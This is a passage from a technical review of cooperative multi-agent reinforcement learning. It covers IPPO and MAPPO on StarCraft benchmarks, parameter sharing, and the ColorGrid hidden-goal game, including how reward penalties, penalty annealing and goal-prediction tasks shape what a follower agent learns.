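| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 82.8 | 84.4 | 37.8 |
| MMM2 | 86.7 | 90.6 | 13.0 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 87.5 | 89.1 | 44.4 |
| 2s3z | 100 | 100 | 99.1 |

The small differences between IPPO and MAPPO mean little because results can vary widely between seeds. On 6h_vs_8z, the standard deviation of IPPO's win rate across seeds was about 33 points. The clearest gap was on a map with 27 friendly units, where IPPO won 69.5% of battles and MAPPO won 93.8%.

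The critic's input mattered a lot. SMAC supplies a global state that describes every unit but omits information important to a particular agent, such as which actions it can currently take. Critics that received only this state did worse on the harder maps. Joining all the agents' observations was no better, because the input became too large. The critics that worked well received the global state plus the agent's own observation, and on a few maps removing the duplicated parts also helped. The choice of input is probably why a critic with more information looked harmful in 2020.

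Yu and colleagues examined four other settings, all with MAPPO:

- **Value normalisation** rescales the returns that the critic has to predict. It never hurt, and it was critical in a navigation task where returns ranged from below −200 to 0.
- **Training epochs** are the passes that PPO makes over each batch of experience. Five or ten worked well on hard maps, while fifteen led to inferior policies. Splitting the batch into four parts was worse still, and MAPPO then solved none of the selected maps.
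- **Clipping** worked best with a range below 0.2. At 0.05 learning was slower on several maps, but final results were consistently good.
- **Batch size** had to exceed a minimum, which varied by task. Beyond it, more data per update often brought no better result and could waste experience.

Few epochs and tight clipping both limit how much a policy changes in one update. Yu and colleagues suspect that this makes the environment steadier for the other agents, which agrees with the 2020 ablation. Every test used a centralised critic, so applying the results to IPPO is an assumption, though a reasonable one for the settings that act on the policy. These settings can make learning steadier when the goal is hidden, but they don't give an agent any information it lacks, so it still has to infer the goal.

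Hanabi comes closer to that problem. In this cooperative card game, players see everyone's cards except their own and rely on a limited supply of hints. With two players, Yu and colleagues' IPPO agents averaged 24.00 points out of 25, slightly more than MAPPO's 23.89. With five players, IPPO fell behind, averaging 20.75 to MAPPO's 23.04.

### One network for everyone, or one each

In most of these experiments, all the agents shared one set of weights. The network processes each agent's observation separately, and training combines the gradients. If five agents play 1,000 steps, the shared network gets 5,000 training examples, whereas separate networks would get 1,000 each. Agents that share weights still act differently when they observe different things.

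The drawback of sharing a policy appears when agents observe the same thing but need to act differently. Suppose two agents must choose opposite actions and the shared policy picks one of them with probability $p$. They succeed with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most one half. As *Guidelines for Applying RL and MARL in Cybersecurity Applications* (2025) explains, adding an identifying number to each agent's observation lets the agents behave differently.

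Yu and colleagues' results are strong evidence for sharing network parameters among agents. Separate networks did nearly as well on the easy map, but on 6h_vs_8z they lowered the win rate from 88.3% to 11.4%. The units on a SMAC team have the same kinds of observations and actions, so what one agent learns is often useful to the rest.

The evidence against parameter sharing comes mostly from other tasks. *HyperMARL* (2024) attributes the failures of sharing to interference, where one agent's update undoes what another has learned, and finds that feeding in the agent's identifying number together with the observation makes the interference worse. Its proposed remedy, a network that generates separate weights for each agent, made gradients less noisy and matched or beat both full sharing and separate networks. For *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement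 Learning* (2025), Li, Mao and colleagues ran 82,620 experiments on robot hands, drones, traffic lights and power grids, and found that sharing could make trained teams less able to cope with disturbances such as noisy observations. They tested MAPPO and two other methods, but not IPPO.

Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, report a more dramatic failure, but they used a deep Q-network, not PPO. They placed 900 agents on a grid, where each played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours and received its own payoff. Cooperation declined as the agents explored more. Dividing the agents into ten groups with separate networks made cooperation less sensitive to exploration, but also much rarer to begin with. An agent in this game gains by exploiting a cooperative neighbour, unlike an agent in a team with one shared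 reward, so the study is weak evidence about IPPO in cooperative tasks.

The evidence on both sides is inconclusive for tasks with a hidden goal. The roles of an informed partner and an uninformed learner differ more than those of two soldiers on the same side of a battle. A shared network would give the learner more data, but much of it would come from an agent that never has to infer the goal.

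### Battles that a fixed script can win

A high win rate in SMAC is weaker evidence that agents can infer hidden information than it seems. If a battle always starts the same way and contains no randomness, some fixed sequence of actions does as well as any policy, so the agents don't need to observe the battlefield.

*SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) tested how far this applies by training agents that received only the time step and their own ID number. With MAPPO, these agents did as well as normal ones on several maps, including 2s3z, and did worse but still won often on others. The only maps where they learned nothing useful with either MAPPO or QMIX were corridor, 6h_vs_8z, 3s5z_vs_3s6z and 5m_vs_6m.

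IPPO had its most striking successes in 2020 on three of these four maps, so a memorised script does not explain those results. The agents had to respond to what they saw, but they did not necessarily have to infer what a teammate knew. Ellis and colleagues call partial observability meaningful only if one agent observes something that matters for another agent's choice but that the other agent does not know and cannot work out from its own observations. They find little of this in SMAC, where units see so far that teammates share most of the relevant information.

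The newer benchmark, SMACv2, randomises the units and their starting positions, so agents can't rely on a fixed script. In an optional harder version, only the first agent to spot an enemy can see it reliably. But random battles don't necessarily make a teammate's information valuable. In *AgentMixer* (2024), MAPPO agents that saw the full state even during test battles did about as well on SMACv2 as ordinary agents.

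A fixed sequence of actions also usually fails when a hidden goal changes at random between episodes. With eight equally likely goals, a sequence that suits only one fails seven times in eight. Hiding the goal also makes the partner's information valuable by design, which SMAC mostly does not do.

### When agents agree on a habit instead

Learning agents can also avoid inference by settling on a convention. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues showed this in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) with a small Prediction Game for four agents. At every step, each agent observes the previous actions of two neighbours, chooses an action and predicts what the other three will choose. The team's reward is the accuracy of its predictions.

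IPPO agents with separate networks, trained over ten seeds, scored 9.97 with memory, close to the best possible, and 9.59 without it. Agents that received no observations still scored 9.23 without memory and 8.94 with it. With no evidence for predicting their partners, these agents all learned to act in a regular pattern that the others could count on.

The convention stopped working when two of the four agents were replaced with programs that followed fixed cycles. Scores fell to between 4.04 and 4.80, even for the agents with memory.

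Then Tessera and colleagues trained new agents alongside such programs from the beginning. Each program repeated an action for several steps before moving to the next, and started every episode at a random point in its cycle. The learner had to work out that starting point by watching. IPPO with memory learned to do this, IPPO without memory did worse, and agents without observations failed.

This is good evidence that IPPO can learn to infer something hidden about a partner. The task is also close to a hidden-goal task with a frozen partner, because the partner's behaviour is fixed and the learner's best action depends on a randomly drawn quantity it can't see. But the learner gets feedback at every step and no penalty for wrong predictions. If the penalty for a wrong prediction equalled the reward for a right one, and the learner could decline to predict, it would be in the same position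 as in the toy case of the coloured blocks. With four possible actions, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, so guessing would lose reward on average and the learner would probably stop predicting before it learned the cycle.

### An audit of 37 scenarios

Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, checked how often standard benchmarks require inference. They trained IPPO and MAPPO, each with and without recurrent memory, on 37 scenarios with ten seeds and no weight sharing. In the fully observable version of the cooking game Overcooked, they used only IPPO. Then they measured what the trained agents' actions depended on.

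Most of their measures use conditional mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one thing improves predictions of another when some third thing is already known. For example, the dependence of an agent's action $A$ on its history $H$, given its current observation $O$, is

$$\frac{I(H; A \mid O)}{\mathcal{H}(A \mid O)},$$

where $\mathcal{H}(A \mid O)$ is the uncertainty about the action that remains once the observation is known. A value of 0 means that the history adds nothing, and a value of 1 that it removes all the remaining uncertainty. Such estimates tend to come out above zero even when there is no real dependence. Tessera and colleagues therefore shuffled each agent's actions within every episode, recomputed the measure, and counted only results above this baseline.

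They asked four questions about each scenario. Does memory raise the return reliably, and do the agents use it? Does a teammate's information help predict an agent's action, beyond what that agent already knows? Are agents' simultaneous actions linked, beyond what their observations explain? Does one agent's past help predict another's next action? The table gives the number of scenarios where the answer to each was yes.

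| Benchmark | Memory helps | Teammate's information matters | Simultaneous actions linked | Past actions linked to a teammate's next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small navigation tasks | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| StarCraft-style battles, original maps | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| StarCraft-style battles, randomised | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Robot bodies with joints split between agents | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
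| Hanabi, two players | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Overcooked, fully observable | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Overcooked, with hidden information | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| All | 16 of 37 | 26 of 37 | 24 of 37 | 30 of 37 |

Memory reliably improved results in 16 of the 37 scenarios, and that count is generous because a scenario qualified if any of the tested set-ups met the criteria. The actions of trained agents depended on history in all 37, so agents often carried information about the past that did not improve their results.

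The StarCraft-style battles come from SMAX, a faster reimplementation of SMAC, and memory helped in all 12 battles. This is compatible with Ellis and colleagues' finding that a script can win many battles, because their scripted agents received the time step, and a network with memory can keep track of time itself. Memory can also help an agent remember an enemy that has moved out of sight. Neither use of memory requires an agent to infer what a teammate wants.

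These results do not show that the 21 scenarios were solved without inference. The newer version of Overcooked deliberately hides information from some of the cooks, and a teammate's information mattered in 9 of its 11 layouts. Yet memory helped in none of the 11, and in nine of them the median difference favoured the agents without it. Perhaps everything a cook needed was visible at the moment it had to act. Or PPO may have failed to train the memory well enough to benefit from it. Tessera and colleagues give this second explanation for Hanabi, where neither IPPO nor MAPPO made good use of memory. They stress that their measures describe the policies these algorithms learned, and a better algorithm might behave differently in the same scenario.

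The navigation tasks were the only group in which every scenario met all four criteria. Two of them are the hidden-goal tasks with messages that Yu and colleagues' IPPO agents solved. Memory raised the return by 14.8 points in the one where an immobile speaker can send only short messages, and by 6.5 in the one where both agents can send richer messages at every step. The gain was 2.5 in the third task, which has no messages. Among the MAPPO agents that Tessera and colleagues examined more closely in these tasks, those with the richer channel relied least on their history.

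A test of hidden-goal learning has to leave the goal out of the learner's current observation, change it between episodes, and make the partner's earlier actions useful evidence about it. SMAC does none of these things. IPPO's results on SMAC show that several agents can learn at once from a shared reward, at least when updates are small, but they give little reason to expect those agents to infer a partner's goal.

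## ColorGrid: how the cost of a wrong guess shapes what the follower learns

ColorGrid is a small game in which one agent must infer another agent's goal by watching it. The goal changes at random and is missing from the learner's observation, but the partner's recent moves reveal it. StarCraft battles mostly do not test this kind of inference. *ColorGrid* (January 2025) introduced the game and reported experiments on independent PPO. In one experiment, the researchers changed only the reward for a correct block, and the trained follower went from taking every block to taking none.

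### The game

Two agents, a leader and a follower, move up, down, left and right on a 32 by 32 grid. Blocks in three colours fill a tenth of the cells, with about 34 blocks of each colour. An agent collects a block by moving onto it, and a new block of the same colour then appears in a random empty cell. At any moment one colour is the goal. By default, collecting a block of that colour earns 1 point and collecting a block of either other colour loses 1. Both agents receive the reward, whichever of them collected the block.

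The leader always knows the goal colour. In the version discussed here, the follower does not, and the agents cannot send messages. The leader can collect blocks alone, so the follower's job is to gather other blocks of the same colour at the same time. ColorGrid penalises agents only for taking the wrong colour, whereas the climbing game can penalise an agent because its partner failed to match its action.

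The goal colour changes with a probability of $\frac{2}{3} \times \frac{1}{32}$, or about 2.08%, at each step, so changes are about 48 steps apart on average. This is the same as redrawing the colour once every 32 steps on average, with a one-in-three chance of drawing the same colour again.

The follower sees the whole grid, including the leader, but a single snapshot does not show which colour the leader has just taken, because that block is gone. The follower has to compare the leader's position with what was in that cell one step earlier, and its network has a recurrent memory layer for this purpose. The inputs listed in the paper do not include rewards, so the follower apparently cannot try a colour and stick with it if it is rewarded, and rewards influence it only through training.

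### Break-even accuracy

Suppose a right block earns $g$, a wrong one costs $c$, and the follower's guess about the colour is right with probability $p$. Taking the block earns $pg - (1-p)c$ on average, and leaving it earns nothing. Taking it therefore pays only if

$$p > \frac{c}{g + c}.$$

The right-hand side is the break-even accuracy. *ColorGrid* kept the penalty for a wrong block at 1 and set the reward for a right one to 4, 2 or 1. With three equally common colours, a blind guess is right a third of the time, so these rewards put the break-even accuracy below, at and above that of a blind guess, respectively.

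| Right block / wrong block | Break-even accuracy | Average per block, guessing blindly | Average per block, copying a pick the leader made 10 steps ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 / −1 | 1/5 | +0.67 | +3.09 |
| +2 / −1 | 1/3 | 0 | +1.46 |
| +1 / −1 | 1/2 | −0.33 | +0.64 |

The last column depends on how quickly the leader's choices go out of date. Suppose the leader took a red block $t$ steps ago, and red was the goal at the time. The chance that the game has not redrawn the colour since then is $(31/32)^t$, and if it has, red is still the goal a third of the time. The probability that red is the goal now is therefore

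$$\frac{1}{3} + \frac{2}{3}\left(\frac{31}{32}\right)^t.$$

This is about 90% after 5 steps, 82% after 10 and 69% after 20, and it falls just below 50% at step 44. Copying the leader's last pick is therefore worthwhile even in the +1 setting, unless the follower has gone more than 43 steps without seeing a new one. Such gaps are rare, because the nearest goal block in a random layout is typically three or four steps away, so a competent leader shows its goal every few steps.

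### Three rewards, three followers

For the main experiment, the researchers trained a leader with independent PPO and then froze it. They trained a follower from scratch beside this leader, once in each reward setting. To isolate the effect of the rewards, they left out two aids they used elsewhere: an extra goal-prediction task and a penalty that rises gradually during training.

In the +4 setting, the follower learned to take every block in its path, whatever the colour. In the +1 setting, it learned to avoid all blocks, including those of the goal colour. It learned to distinguish colours only in the +2 setting, where it often took the right blocks but still took some wrong ones. The researchers note that such mistakes would be unacceptable from a human helper in a job where errors have serious consequences. They also think real assistance mostly resembles the +1 setting, since many possible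 actions do harm and only a few help.

ColorGrid compared these followers with a scripted one that does no learning. The scripted follower moves to neighbouring empty cells until the leader collects a block, then takes the shortest path to a block of the last colour the leader took. It ignores the direction in which the leader is walking, which could reveal a change of goal before the next pick, and it doesn't treat older picks as less reliable. It still clearly outscored all three trained followers.

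The frozen leader scored about as well as a scripted leader that always walks to the nearest goal block, so the trained followers had a competent partner whose behaviour revealed its goal. The scripted follower shows that this information was good enough to act on.

### How PPO reaches each outcome

In ColorGrid, each batch of experience consists of 128 steps in each of 16 copies of the game. An untrained follower that wanders at random visits roughly 60 different cells in 128 steps, so it hits about 6 blocks, or 96 per batch. About 32 of these have the goal colour. About 32 have the colour that the leader took last, and if that information is right 90% of the time, 29 of those 32 are correct. Of the other 64, only 3 are correct. The rewards from one early batch would look roughly like this:

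| Setting | 32 blocks that match the leader's last pick | 64 blocks that don't | All 96 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 / −1 | +113 | −49 | +64 |
| +2 / −1 | +55 | −55 | 0 |
| +1 / −1 | +26 | −58 | −32 |

The evidence that copying works is strong in all three settings, but the follower can use it only if its network already distinguishes blocks that match the leader's last pick from other blocks. At the start of training the network can't do this. The follower has to learn to notice the leader's picks, remember their colour and compare it with nearby blocks. Telling a block from an empty cell is far easier, since the input marks the blocks directly. So the first thing PPO can learn is whether blocks in general are good or bad, which depends largely on the value in the last column.

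In the +1 setting, the follower learns that blocks are bad and avoids them, as the learner does in the toy case of coloured blocks. The more it avoids them, the fewer blocks it hits in the next batch. Once it hits a tenth as many, only about three of them match the leader's last pick. The follower collapses to inaction because the experience from which it could learn to copy disappears before it has formed the memory that copying needs. Meanwhile, its own contribution rises from about −2 per 128 steps to 0, so its learning curve looks like progress.

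In the +4 setting, the follower learns that blocks are good and starts taking all of them, even though skipping the wrong ones would raise its reward. It hits plenty of blocks of every colour, so it doesn't lack data on them. The ColorGrid paper calls this a local optimum. The follower probably stays there partly because it takes nearly every block, so it seldom finds out that skipping some would have been better.

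In the +2 setting, the average reward for a block is zero, so PPO has no incentive to seek or avoid blocks in general. The follower keeps hitting both kinds, and even a slight ability to tell them apart immediately increases its reward.

The rewards also determine how strong the follower's evidence must be before it should change what the follower does. Suppose a block lies next to the follower, whose evidence points to one colour with probability $q$, and the other two colours are equally likely. In the +2 setting, the follower should take the indicated colour and leave the others whenever its evidence is better than chance. In the +1 setting, it should leave every block until $q$ passes 50%. In the +4 setting, it should take every block until $q$ passes 60%, because below that even the less likely colours each have a better than one-in-five chance of being right. The 60% threshold ignores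 walking distance. Even in the +4 setting, a follower deciding which of two distant blocks to walk towards should use weaker evidence. Weaker evidence has no such use in the +1 setting, because walking to a block that is right 45% of the time still loses points on average.

The researchers explain the +1 setting a little differently. They attribute the failure to sparse rewards, arguing that the follower rarely happens to take a goal block shortly after the leader has taken one. The estimates above suggest that this is not so rare at first, with about 29 cases per batch, and becomes rare when the follower starts to avoid blocks. Both accounts describe the same final state, but they imply different remedies. If rewards were simply too sparse, adding rewards for getting close to goal blocks should help. The researchers tried this, and the follower still did poorly in settings where a random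 block loses points on average. They attributed that to the remaining penalty on exploration.

### The same collapse in language models

Researchers who train language models have found a similar collapse and worked out its mathematics in more detail. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies models that gain 1 point for a correct answer, lose $\lambda$ for a wrong one and get 0 for declining to answer. The break-even accuracy is $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, the formula above with $g = 1$ and $c = \lambda$. A model that maximised its expected score would answer whenever its chance of being right exceeded that accuracy. The paper proves that a model trained by following the gradient can instead drift towards declining every question, including those where answering would raise its expected score.

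The reason lies in how a gradient acts on a probability. If the model answers with probability $\sigma$ and the average reward for answering is $m$, the push on its tendency to answer is

$$\sigma(1-\sigma)\,m.$$

When $\sigma$ is one half, the push is $m/4$. When $\sigma$ is 1%, it is about $m/100$, so training barely pushes a model that has nearly stopped answering to start again, even on a question where $m$ is positive and answering would increase the expected reward. The push is also small when $\sigma$ is near 100%, which fits the ColorGrid follower that takes everything.

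This drift requires that answering every question loses points on average, that the model can choose to decline, and that a shared mechanism sets its tendency to answer across questions. If the model could adjust its tendency to answer each question separately, losses on hard questions would not make it stop answering easy ones. The ColorGrid follower seems to meet these conditions in the +1 setting. Taking blocks at random loses points on average, the follower can walk around blocks, and one network handles every situation on the grid. A penalty for taking a red block while the leader collects blue also makes the follower less likely to take a blue one, at least until the network has learned to tell the two cases apart.

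Che and colleagues also saw the collapse in practice. Within ten training updates, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model stopped answering questions it could still solve. The parallel with ColorGrid is an analogy, because their theorems describe a single decision about whether to answer, while the follower makes long sequences of moves and has to learn the relevant evidence as it goes.

PPO's entropy bonus should in principle keep the follower exploring, but Che and colleagues show that the push from such a bonus fades along with the push from the reward as $\sigma$ approaches zero. In ColorGrid the bonus, which has a weight of 0.01, is also too small to matter much. If a block lies on one side of the follower, choosing all four directions equally often earns $0.01 \times \ln(4/3)$, or about 0.003, more bonus than choosing equally among the other three. But it also gives the follower a one-in-four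 chance of taking a block that loses a third of a point on average. That is an expected loss of 0.083, almost thirty times the extra bonus.

A much larger entropy bonus might keep the follower trying blocks, but it would also change which behavior the algorithm favors. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives a small example in which the agent first chooses between two states. In one, a narrow range of precise actions earns 1 point and every other action loses 20. In the other, every action loses 1. Soft actor-critic, which maximizes entropy as well as reward, learned to go to the state where it always lost, because it could act at random there without losing more. PPO learned the right choice. In ColorGrid, the follower can similarly move at random through empty parts of the grid without taking any blocks, so a stronger bonus would not necessarily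 teach it to collect the right ones.

### What the frozen leader rules out

Non-stationarity from a learning partner cannot explain the +1 result, because the leader is frozen. The goal still changes, but always with the same probability, and the leader's response to it is fixed, so the follower faces a single-agent problem.

A single agent can also collapse to inaction. In a standard single-agent exercise from the Gym library of test environments, a car has to climb a hill, with a reward of 100 for reaching the top and a penalty for using the engine. According to its documentation, *MountainCarContinuous v0*, an agent that doesn't reach the top soon enough will learn that it is better not to move.

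Training in ColorGrid can collapse even when the goal isn't hidden. When the researchers told both agents the goal colour and applied the full penalty from the start, training also ended with agents that avoided blocks. Both agents were learning in those runs, so they don't exactly match the frozen-leader experiment, but they fit the account above. An untrained network hasn't yet learned to use the goal signal, so early in training blocks lose points on average whether or not the agent receives the signal. Hiding the goal makes matters worse because the follower must learn much more before it can do better than a blind guess.

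Recurrent agents can learn to model a frozen partner under other conditions. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) paired a learner with fixed, pre-trained partners. The partner's traits, such as how quickly it could do each task, varied between episodes, and the learner could discover them only by watching. Learners came to represent their partners internally, but only when this mattered. In ColorGrid, knowing the goal matters a great deal to a follower that infers it well. In the +1 setting, it does not yet matter to a follower whose inferences are right less than half the time, as is the case for every PPO learner at the start of training. Penalties can also encourage learning from a partner, as they do in the grid game Goal Cycle.

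The changing goal alone does not explain the failure either. *ColorGrid* tested goal changes with a probability of 0, 25%, 50% and 75% per step, and the rewards differed little. The similar results at the three higher rates are unsurprising. At 25%, the leader's last pick is more than 50% reliable for only two steps, and at 50% and 75% it is no more than 50% reliable after one step. At 0, the researchers expected the follower simply to learn to collect one fixed colour. It did no better than at the other rates, which suggests that the penalties incurred during exploration or the sparse rewards caused the failure.

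It is harder to tell how much credit assignment contributed. The researchers define the reward as shared, but also say they chose independent PPO so that each agent's reward would depend on its own actions. If the follower did receive the shared reward, it got points for the leader's blocks every few steps, whatever it did. That would add noise to its learning in all three settings, but would not alone explain why it took everything in one and nothing in another.

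ColorGrid doesn't show whether MAPPO would have done better, because the researchers did not use it. Their reason was that the leader and the follower cannot share policy and value networks, but MAPPO doesn't require shared networks. Even if the critic knew the goal colour, a follower that didn't know it would still get an average reward of −0.33 for taking a block in the +1 setting, so the early push towards avoiding blocks would remain.

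### How much weight the results can bear

Each of the three followers comes from a single training run, all with the same seed. The scripted agents' scores are averages over 100 seeds, but those agents aren't trained, so their scores don't show how much PPO's results vary. Independent PPO's results sometimes varied widely between seeds in the StarCraft battles, so one run per follower is weak evidence.

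The two extreme outcomes are still fairly believable. Both follow from the sign of the average reward for a random block, and the collapse to inaction appeared again in other ColorGrid runs that the researchers averaged over three seeds. The partial success in the +2 setting is much less certain. The average reward there is zero, so with another seed, chance in the early batches could have pushed the follower towards taking every block or none.

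The researchers suggest several remedies that they did not test. One is to train the follower to imitate the scripted copier before switching to PPO. The follower would then start PPO with an accuracy well above 50%, so collecting blocks would earn points from the first batch, even in the +1 setting. Another is to reward the follower only for what its own action adds to the value of the leader's action. This would address credit assignment but would not reduce the points lost on early guesses. They also propose letting the follower explicitly estimate the leader's reward function as it plays.

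As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published results for any of these ideas on ColorGrid or repeated the frozen-leader experiment with more seeds.

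## ColorGrid: which changes to training and network helped

The followers that learned to take every block, or none, trained without two aids used in other runs. One is penalty annealing, which starts the penalty for a wrong block at zero and raises it during training. The other is an extra task, predicting the goal colour. With both aids, independent PPO learned to collect the right blocks, but the clearest evidence for this comes from runs in which both agents could see the goal.

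### Two aids, tested with the goal in view

*ColorGrid* compared all four combinations of the two aids. Each agent received the current goal colour as an input, so neither had to infer it. The researchers trained each combination for 80 million steps with three seeds and measured the pair's net reward over 128 steps. A pair that never touched a block would score 0.

| | Penalty annealing | Full penalty from the start |
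|---|---|---|
| Goal prediction | 48.8 | −0.7 |
| No goal prediction | 32.8 | −1.0 |

Without annealing, the agents learned to avoid blocks, and adding the prediction task barely changed that. They learned to collect blocks once annealing was used, and the prediction task then added 16 points. The best of these set-ups produced the frozen leader used in the experiment with three reward settings.

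Much of ColorGrid's difficulty therefore has nothing to do with inferring a goal.

The score of 32.8 has several possible explanations. An agent that always walks to the nearest goal block needs about three and a half steps per block, so it would collect roughly 37 blocks in 128 steps. If the score counts each block once, 48.8 takes two working agents, but a single agent could earn 32.8 while its partner did nothing. Two seeds at 48.8 and one collapsed seed at 0 would also average close to that, at 32.5. The researchers published only averages, so it is unclear whether the prediction task gets a second agent to collect blocks, makes a collapse rarer, or makes both agents more skilful. If the score instead adds up a shared reward for both agents, each block counts twice, and even 48.8 doesn't prove that both worked.

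### Raising the penalty gradually

The penalty for a wrong block is zero for the first 4 million steps. It then rises in a straight line, reaches 1 at 10 million steps and stays there for the remaining 70 million. The break-even accuracy rises with it:

| Training steps | Penalty for a wrong block | Break-even accuracy | Average reward for a random block |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 4 million | 0 | 0% | +0.33 |
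| 5.5 million | 0.25 | 20% | +0.17 |
| 7 million | 0.5 | 33% | 0 |
| 8.5 million | 0.75 | 43% | −0.17 |
| from 10 million | 1 | 50% | −0.33 |

Annealing lets agents earn points by taking blocks at random until step 7 million. With 2,048 steps per batch, PPO makes about 3,400 of the run's roughly 39,000 updates by then. The collapse that Che and colleagues analysed in language models requires that acting blindly loses points, and during this period it does not.

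Agents that know the goal can earn more by using it, even while wrong blocks carry no penalty. An agent that takes every block regardless of colour finds one about every two steps, and a third of them are right, so it earns about 21 points in 128 steps. An agent that heads only for goal blocks earns about 37. So by the time wrong blocks are penalised, an informed agent has probably learned to head for the right colour and mainly has to learn to walk around the others.

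A similar schedule helped a single agent with no hidden goal. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) describes a simulated walker that stands still early in training, because a random policy falls over far more often than it moves forward. Raising the weight of the fall penalty from 0.01 to 1 during training significantly increased the walker's early progress over ten trials. The walker was trained with a variant of soft actor-critic, not PPO. That algorithm eventually produced good walkers without the schedule too, whereas ColorGrid agents trained without annealing had still not recovered after 80 million steps.

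In *CURO*, Shi, Liu and Peng (2022) used smaller penalties early in training to overcome relative overgeneralisation, the problem seen in the climbing game. In one of their tasks, eight predators hunt eight prey on a grid. Two predators that catch a prey together earn 10 points, and a predator that tries alone loses 2. The value-based method QMIX never reached a positive score when it trained with the full penalty from the start, but it solved the task when it trained with a reduced penalty first.

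Shi and colleagues warn that agents can lose what they learned in the easy task soon after the full penalty begins, because most of their new experience is bad. With QMIS, they prevented this by carrying over stored experience from the easy task. PPO can't do this because it learns only from fresh experience. For two other methods that also store no old experience, transferring only what the networks had learned still improved results on simulated robots.

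ColorGrid raises the penalty gradually to avoid a sudden jump, but it follows a fixed schedule whether or not the agents can tell colours apart yet. Shi and colleagues instead train at each penalty level until learning converges before moving to the next. There is no general rule for the right pace. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a review of rewards that change during training, Bahrpeyma (2026) describes the relationship between the rate of change and the learner's stability as unresolved.

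### Predicting the goal colour

Each agent's network condenses the grid into 192 numbers, which its policy and its critic both use. For the prediction task, the researchers added a small network that reads the same 192 numbers and outputs a probability $\hat{c}_i$ that colour $i$ is the goal. Training then minimises

$$L = L_{\text{PPO}} - \kappa \sum_{i=1}^{3} c_i \log \hat{c}_i,$$

where $L_{\text{PPO}}$ is the ordinary PPO loss, $c_i$ is 1 for the true goal colour and 0 for the others, and $\kappa$ is the weight of the prediction task. With the default weight of 0.2, assigning a third to each colour adds 0.22 to the loss, and assigning 90% to the right colour adds only 0.02. Reducing this extra loss also adjusts the shared layers, so the 192 numbers come to contain the goal colour in a form that the policy can use.

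The prediction task helps even agents that receive the goal colour as input. The colour enters the network as three numbers alongside 43,264 others that describe the grid, and the next layer reduces them all to 192. Rewards train the network to preserve the colour information only when the agent reaches blocks, while the prediction task does so at every step.

The prediction task helped when blocks were scarce. The researchers halved the density to 5%, which leaves about 17 blocks of each colour, and again showed both agents the goal. Without the prediction task, the agents became inactive once the penalty began to rise at 4 million steps. This is roughly what would happen to agents that ignore colour, since their reward per block starts to fall at 4 million steps and turns negative after 7 million. With the task given a weight of 0.2, the agents recovered and learned to collect the right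 blocks. A weight of 0.4 gave worse results, so the weight needs tuning.

The researchers also compared adding the goal colour to the 43,264 numbers with adding it after the network had condensed them. At 10% density, adding it early was not substantially better. They suggest that both versions have enough layers after the goal enters to make use of it. If these runs kept the default prediction task, however, that task would have made up for a poor entry point, so the comparison would be more informative without it.

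The loss needs the true goal colour as a label at every training step. A simulator can supply this label even when the follower can't see the goal, and the follower doesn't need it after training. A robot learning beside a person has no such label unless someone records what the person wants.

Whether a loss like this helps depends on how well PPO does alone. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) trained recurrent PPO agents on small tasks with a hidden state, and also trained some of them to predict that state. On simple tasks, the prediction loss added almost nothing because PPO had already learned to recover the state by training on rewards alone. The benefit was larger on tasks where PPO alone failed. The paper treats the result as an upper bound on what prediction can achieve, since a deployed system would not have the true state as a label.

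Prediction tasks that don't use the hidden goal have had mixed results. *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) trained agents to predict their teammates' movements and rewards, which improved play in predator-prey and football games. In *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025), independent PPO agents did worse in almost all cases when they had to predict other players' positions and inventories, a variant of the next-state prediction used in Goal Cycle.

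Che and colleagues' remedy for their language models resembles ColorGrid's prediction task in one respect. During training, their model must answer every question and state its confidence, and a scoring rule rewards it for honest probabilities. Only after training does the model decline to answer when its confidence is below the break-even threshold. Because the model states its confidence on every training question, the signal that trains the confidence doesn't fade.

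ColorGrid's prediction task has the same advantage, because an agent predicts the goal colour at every step even if it never takes a block. But the agent's policy still learns from penalties whether to take blocks, which is probably why prediction without annealing scored only −0.7. A closer equivalent would train the follower's prediction separately and add a fixed rule that takes a block only if its colour is more than 50% likely to be the goal.

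### One agent does all the work

The two agents don't always learn at the same speed. In the ColorGrid experiments, the faster learner collected the goal blocks near the slower one, which then had few chances to earn a reward and ended up collecting nothing.

The shortage of goal blocks is local. The total doesn't fall, because a new one appears in a random cell whenever an agent takes one. Suppose the faster agent has cleared half of the goal blocks around its partner and left all the wrong ones. The share of right blocks there falls from a third to a fifth. Under the full penalty, the slower agent then loses 0.6 points on average for each block it takes at random, compared with 0.33 before. As one agent improves, the other therefore loses more points while learning.

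Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, described a related "lazy agent" problem in teams where one controller chooses every agent's actions. Once one agent has learned something useful, the other's exploration disrupts it and lowers the team's reward, so the other stops exploring. In football, for example, the weaker scorer learns not to shoot. In ColorGrid, the slower agent stops mainly because the rewards around it have gone, rather than because it hinders its partner.

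Sunehag and colleagues recommend sharing weights between agents to avoid the problem. This would be easy in ColorGrid when both agents know the goal, since one network could play both roles and neither agent could stay ahead for long. It is harder when only the leader knows the goal. The leader can then start earning reward while the follower is still learning to interpret its moves, so the hidden goal makes unequal progress likely.

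### Annealing with a hidden goal

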